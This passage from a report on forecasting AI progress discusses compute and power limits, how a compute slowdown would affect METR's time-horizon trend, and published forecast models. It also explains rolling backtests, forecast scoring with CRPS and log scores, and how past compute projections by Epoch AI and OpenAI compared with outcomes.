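Power can be treated the same way. In a hypothetical case where the electricity available to the largest site could at most double each year and chips delivered 1.4 times as many operations per unit of energy each year, the compute used in a run of fixed length could grow at most 2.8-fold a year. A company's share of the world's chips also can't grow forever. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* multiplied 2.25-fold yearly growth in global compute by a 1.5-fold yearly rise in the leading company's share to get 3.4-fold yearly growth through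 December 2027. When the share levels off, the company's growth rate falls to 2.25-fold a year.

### A compute slowdown and METR's time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues apply this reasoning to METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the horizon is a power function of effective compute, that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute. Growth in the horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. These assumptions also rule out AI research that accelerates itself without more hardware.

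The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. It assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its past pace. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028. This delays the forecast date for 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80% reliability by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period.

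Whitfill and colleagues' evidence for the power function comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted compute for how well each run balanced model size and data. The points level off slightly at the top, and when they allowed for that, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

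The weaker assumption is that efficiency follows compute. It can't be tested on the model families, because their algorithms hardly vary. It also can't be tested on the steady historical growth of the horizon and compute, because both would have grown steadily even if efficiency had improved independently of compute. The calculation is a conditional forecast, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

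Later measurements have outpaced its baseline. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a doubling time of around four months in the recent data, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the time horizon would reach one month around mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

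If the horizon grew 1.75 times as fast, strict proportionality would require compute growth to have risen by the same ratio. Training compute shows no such rise, although the paper uses total research compute, which may have behaved differently. The central mechanism is untested because the slowdown hasn't happened yet. A compute slowdown in 2028 could still delay milestones beyond a one-month horizon.

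### How published models project the two inputs

Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecast comes closest to extrapolating the two series. It multiplies spending by computation per dollar, then by algorithmic efficiency, and compares the result with an uncertain estimate of the computation required for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects would rival the industrial revolution. Each simulation draws its own growth rates once and caps both spending and efficiency gains. The median cap is about 0.14% of world output for spending on a single training run and about five orders of magnitude for efficiency gains.

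The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date are 2025, 2029 and 2084. The late tail is long partly because some histories reach their ceilings before they meet the requirement, and 9% of histories haven't met it by 2100. The model has no yearly shocks or breaks, and it draws the growth rates of spending and efficiency independently.

Even the documented inputs for spending growth leave some doubt. The description gives an 80% interval of 146% to 246% a year, but the simulation specification uses a mean of 63%, which matches the interval from before an October 2023 revision. Taken literally, these rates would give spending levels that differ by a factor of 8 to 40 after five years of uncapped growth.

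*GATE* and the AI Futures model instead calculate efficiency from research. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, an imaginary planner divides investment between hardware and research, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The AI Futures Project's model takes the leading company's compute and staff as given. It calculates research effort from experimental compute, coding labour (human and AI) and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. It then uses an ideas-production equation to convert that effort into gains in software efficiency.

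| Model | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Capped spending × computation per dollar | Steady rate within each history, with a ceiling | Yearly shocks, breaks, correlated growth rates |
| *GATE* | Investment chosen within the model | Research spending | Data limits, gains that vary with scale |
| AI Futures | Assumed path for the leading company | Experiments, labour and research taste | Separate data limits, automated hardware research |
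| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projected spending, then steady growth | Experimental compute | AI research labour, transition delays |

Epoch AI cautions that extrapolative models can give wider distributions than models with an explicit economic mechanism, and can overstate the chance of very late dates. But the mechanism may be wrong, so a narrower distribution isn't necessarily more accurate.

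Changes to a model can move its forecast by years. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures model put one estimate of when AI would outperform human coders about five years later than the team's previous model did. Around one year of the difference came from slower projected growth in compute and staff, another from counting experimental compute as a research input, and most of the rest from a smaller assumed boost from AI research assistance. The team attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. Eli Lifland, a team member, used his judgement to widen the model's output distribution to allow for unknown mistakes. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the automation of coding were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085.

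The forecasts then moved earlier again. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, another member, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, added two ways to set the effective compute needed for automated coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. However, the team had not updated its compute and labour series since December. The update also made explicit that the forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or voluntary pauses. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, whose title put the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi lists it among several revisions that followed a METR report and argues that forecasters should have made many of these changes months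 earlier.

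## Testing a forecast against what happened

Published forecasts of AI progress change often, and finding out whether the old forecast or the new one was more accurate requires comparing dated forecasts with later outcomes. An analyst can test a time-series model this way without waiting years, by fitting it only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterward.

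### The rolling test

The standard procedure is rolling-origin evaluation, which Farmer and Lafond used for their hindcasts. The analyst forecasts from one date (the origin), records the error, then moves the origin forward and repeats. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the main choices as the size of the test set, the forecast horizon, the distance between origins, and whether the fitting window expands or keeps a fixed length. An expanding window gives each fit more data, but a fixed-length window adapts faster when the growth rate changes.

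The example series has only six values, too few for such a test, so we use Epoch AI's table of notable models to extend the year-end record back to 2010, when it was 5.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The first forecast origin in the test below is the end of 2015, after five yearly steps. The two trend filters use the fixed weights from the section on score-driven models (0.65 for the level and 0.20 for the growth rate) and start from the random walk's 2015 level and drift.

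| Method | Root mean squared error, one year ahead (10 forecasts) | Root mean squared error, three years ahead (8 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| Straight line | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Trend filter, normal noise | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Trend filter, Student-t noise | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 0.72 corresponds to a factor of about five. The straight line was too high in all eight three-year forecasts because the record grew faster before 2016 than afterwards. The filters did slightly better than the random walk, but their weights come from variances chosen with knowledge of the 2020–2025 data, which a forecaster in 2015 would not have had.

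### Using the data as they stood

A more serious flaw is that the test uses today's revised compute estimates, which hide a very large forecasting failure. In the current table, Google's translation system GNMT holds the record at the end of 2017, with 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. From there, the random walk forecasts 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the end of 2020, about three times the true record. But a forecaster in 2018 would have used OpenAI's comparison, which put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. With that value, the same calculation gives a forecast about 280 times too high.

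Economists have the same problem with employment and output figures, which statistical agencies revise for years. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, gives each value two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when it became available. A forecast may use only values available at its origin. Because the outcome will also be revised, Ahmed scores each forecast against both the first published value and the value current a fixed time later, 180 days by default. Ahmed has so far tested this procedure only on synthetic data, but the logic applies directly to compute estimates.

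Economists can recover old figures from ALFRED, an archive of past data releases. A compute forecaster similarly needs dated copies of Epoch AI's table that show which models it contained. By November 2026, the database described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* was about thirty times as large as Epoch AI's 2022 sample, and many of the additions are older models that an earlier forecaster could not have included.

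Hindsight can also influence the analyst's choices. For example, it is easy to drop the AlphaGo systems as outliers once later models have shown that they were unusual. Pretrained forecasting models are another risk, because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

### What to score

The simplest score is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the outcome and the point forecast. If the forecast is 26.3 and the outcome is 26.7, the error is 0.4, so the outcome was about 2.5 times the forecast. If errors were measured in raw FLOP, the latest and largest models would dominate the average.

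Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Even if ten independent 90% intervals are correct, there is a 7% chance that they will contain seven or fewer outcomes. If the intervals really cover only 70% of outcomes, there is still a 38% chance that they will contain at least eight of the ten.

Intervals that are too wide also score well on coverage. In the rolling test, the random walk's 90% intervals contained all eight three-year outcomes, but they extended 2.2 to 3.9 orders of magnitude in each direction, and no error exceeded 40% of that distance. Analysts should therefore report interval width alongside coverage.

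Two scores judge the whole forecast distribution at once. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with a step at the outcome y, and lower is better:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\right]^2 dx$$

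The symbol **1** equals one when x is at least y, and zero otherwise. For a normal forecast with standard deviation s and an error of z standard deviations, the integral is

$$s\left[z\left(2\Phi(z) - 1\right) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and density. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

Suppose two forecasters both predict 26.3, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other with 0.8. The table compares their scores for the actual 2025 record of 26.7 and for a hypothetical record of 27.3:

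| Outcome | Log score, narrow forecast | Log score, wide forecast | CRPS, narrow forecast | CRPS, wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 | −0.60 | −0.82 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 27.3 | −5.27 | −1.48 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The narrow forecast scores slightly better when the miss is small and worse when it is large. The log score penalizes the large miss much more heavily than the CRPS does, so it can let one bad compute estimate determine the result of a whole comparison. The CRPS is also more practical for a record series, because a good model gives a positive probability to the record not changing, and a density-based log score cannot fairly compare that model with one that spreads its probability smoothly.

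### Why so few tests are independent

The errors of three-year forecasts made one year apart share two of their three yearly shocks. If the record follows a random walk with known drift, the errors of τ-year forecasts made j years apart have a correlation of 1 − j/τ for j up to τ. The eight three-year forecasts in the rolling test therefore estimate the average error as precisely as three independent forecasts would. Starting a new forecast every month would produce many more forecasts but add almost no information. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends small steps between forecast origins for the fullest evaluation and notes that the test periods may then overlap. The overlap is harmless if the analyst doesn't count the overlapping forecasts as separate evidence.

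Forecasters usually compare two models by averaging the differences between their losses across origins and dividing that average by its standard error. The Diebold–Mariano test, from 1995, uses a standard error that allows for correlation. Another option is to resample blocks of neighbouring dates. Ahmed warns that failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equally good.

In the rolling test, the random walk's mean squared error three years ahead was 0.051 higher than the normal filter's. The standard error of this difference is 0.086 even if we treat the eight forecasts as independent. The filter was more accurate than the random walk from four forecast origins, less accurate from three, and equally accurate from the first.

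A rough formula shows how much data a firm conclusion would need. Suppose the worse model's forecast equals the better one's plus an independent error, and its mean squared error is higher by a fraction p. For the difference to reach two standard errors, the number of independent forecasts has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{p} + 8$$

In the rolling test p is 0.11, which would require about 155 three-year periods without overlap. The years since 2010 contain only five.

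### Epoch AI's retrodiction

The best-known check on a compute trend is Epoch AI's 2024 retrodiction, which applies a forecasting method to events that have already happened. It starts from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold each year from there, it reaches 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> by December 2023, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the same dates. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so both growth rates give results within a factor of about two of the estimates.

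This shows that steady growth from a single starting model describes 2020 to 2023 well. It does not test whether anyone could have forecast the growth, because Epoch AI estimated the four- to fivefold range from data that included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The two outcomes are also closely related, since they share the first 34 months of the same path.

Epoch AI also made a projection using only data from before GPT-3, when training compute had grown 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, these rates give 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by December 2023. Compared with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the first is 2.8 times too low and the second 5.4 times too high. Epoch AI calls the projection "reasonably consistent" with the outcomes, though significantly more uncertain. This description is generous, because the two results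 differ by a factor of 15 and the frontier rate, the natural choice for forecasting the largest run, had the larger error. Reaching Gemini 1.0 Ultra required growth of 4.3 times a year, which lies in the gap between the 90% intervals for the two earlier rates, 2.7 to 3.8 and 5.9 to 8.0.

Models released since 2024 provide a test of the four- to fivefold range. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the range implies 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 at an estimated 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup>. However, a fair test fixes its dates in advance instead of using release dates, because a record series is at its highest relative to trend on the day of a new record. At the end of 2024, even fourfold growth implied 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than four times the known record. At the end of 2025, the range was 1.8 to 2.8 times too high.

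### What became of the 2018 trend

The trend that OpenAI published in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, failed by a much wider margin. It implies 29 doublings between AlphaGo Zero, at 1.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in October 2017, and the end of 2025, which would put the largest run at about 8 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. That is roughly 150,000 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run known by then. The extrapolation would still be nearly 700 times too high if it started from today's much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero.

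OpenAI made no forecast for 2025, and it expected cost to limit the trend eventually. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) examined how long such growth could remain affordable. Anyone who extended the fitted line without a limit was soon wrong, because GPT-3's compute was only about 1/280 of the extrapolated value when it appeared.

A 2021 forum post titled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the previous three years. It estimated that staying on trend required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

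The post also shows how much the assessment of a forecast can depend on one estimate. A commenter cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which would have left the trend roughly on track. The post's author calculated 2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and another commenter corrected this to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Epoch AI's table now lists 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The slowdown after 2017 also looks much milder in that table, where the record for training compute rises 47-fold between GNMT and GPT-3. The 2018 trend was badly wrong on either set of data, but the claim that growth almost stopped depends on the old figure for AlphaGo Zero.

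### Projections made since 2022

Epoch AI's 2022 study gave two growth rates that we can now test. Starting from today's estimate for FLAN, the record at the end of 2021, a doubling every six months gives 5.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the end of 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. The study's ten-month doubling time for large-scale models gives 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nine times too low. The close match for the six-month rate is partly luck, because the FLAN estimate is doubtful. Starting from ERNIE 3.0 Titan instead halves both forecasts, but the six-month rate is still more accurate than the ten-month rate.

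Epoch AI also published a simulation, *Projecting compute trends*, based on the same data. For 2025 it projected a largest run of 10<sup>25.90</sup> FLOP, with an interval from 10<sup>25.33</sup> to 10<sup>26.14</sup>. The projection specifies only the year, and whether it counts as a success depends on the date used. On 1 January 2025 the record was 10<sup>25.70</sup>, inside the interval. Grok 3 raised the record above the interval on 17 February, and by the end of the year the record was 3.6 times the upper limit.

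The interval was narrow on the high side because the simulation allowed growth to slow sharply but did not allow for a single unusually large run. Each simulated path had its own growth rate and its own date for a return towards Moore's law, but no yearly shocks. The projection for 2030 is 10<sup>28.67</sup>, with a lower limit of 10<sup>26.71</sup> that Grok 4 had nearly reached five years early. Epoch AI stressed that it was projecting past trends, not giving its best predictions, so the miss is stronger evidence against the method than against Epoch AI's judgement.

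A third projection, from Epoch AI, was that there would be ten notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026. Epoch AI's table lists only three, but the recent data has too many gaps for this count to test the projection.

Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency are even harder to check. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants predicted how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier to AlexNet's level by the end of 2024 and 2030. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* converts the answers into yearly efficiency growth of 0.09 to 0.20 orders of magnitude for superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, and 0.15 to 0.23 for experts. Later estimates of about 0.4 suggest that both groups' forecasts were too low, but they measure progress on other tasks or at other performance levels.

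Nobody seems to have published an outcome for the question itself. One team in the tournament noticed that OpenAI's public leaderboard for such efficiency gains had received no submissions. An efficiency forecast can be tested only if someone still maintains the measure when the forecast falls due. The tournament also asked about spending on the largest training run by the end of 2024. The median forecasts were $35 million and $60 million, and again no separate result appears to be available.

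The tournament's overall results support using simple baselines. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters failed to beat either a no-change rule or trend extrapolation on the 38 questions with known answers. The median of all forecasts was more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours simple rules. The rolling test shows that no change is a very weak baseline for training compute, where a forecasting method needs to beat the random walk with drift.

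### A minimum standard for a more complex model

Before preferring a state-space or score-driven model to a random walk with drift, a forecaster should require it to pass a comparison with these conditions:

1. All models use the data available at each origin, and the analyst fixes their weights, priors and outlier rules before scoring.
2. The forecasts cover one and three years ahead, on dates set in advance.
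3. The new model has a lower average CRPS at both horizons, with interval coverage that is no worse.
4. It also beats a random walk that includes measurement noise. Otherwise it could win merely because the plain random walk's intervals are too wide.
5. Its advantage survives the removal of any single origin and a switch from year-end to mid-year records.
6. The advantage exceeds two standard errors, calculated with a method that allows for overlapping forecasts.

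The normal filter in the rolling test fails this standard. It uses revised data and weights chosen later, and it loses almost all of its advantage in three-year forecasts if the 2019 origin is removed. Both root mean squared errors are then 0.72.

No one appears to have published a rolling test of a state-space or score-driven model on training compute or algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI compared eight curves six months ahead, but on capability scores, and Erdil and colleagues' held-out test was on a chess program. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts and the simulations by Koopman and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI forecasting more broadly lacks both resolved forecasts for checking calibration and independent validation of its influential models.

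Meeting all six conditions is hard with only 16 yearly values, and no model is likely to meet the last one using the compute record alone. Pooling data from several series helps, as it did for technology costs. An analyst could set the weights on one group of series, such as individual companies' largest models, and test them on another. The NanoGPT speedrun has enough records to compare updating rules over horizons of a few weeks.

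An analyst cannot choose between the two complex models by comparing their forecast accuracy on AI data. The largest loss that Koopman and colleagues found for well-chosen score-driven models was 2.5%, and by the formula above, detecting even a loss of that size would take about 650 independent forecasts. The analyst can reasonably choose on practical grounds instead, such as how easily each model handles irregular release dates or gross errors in the data.
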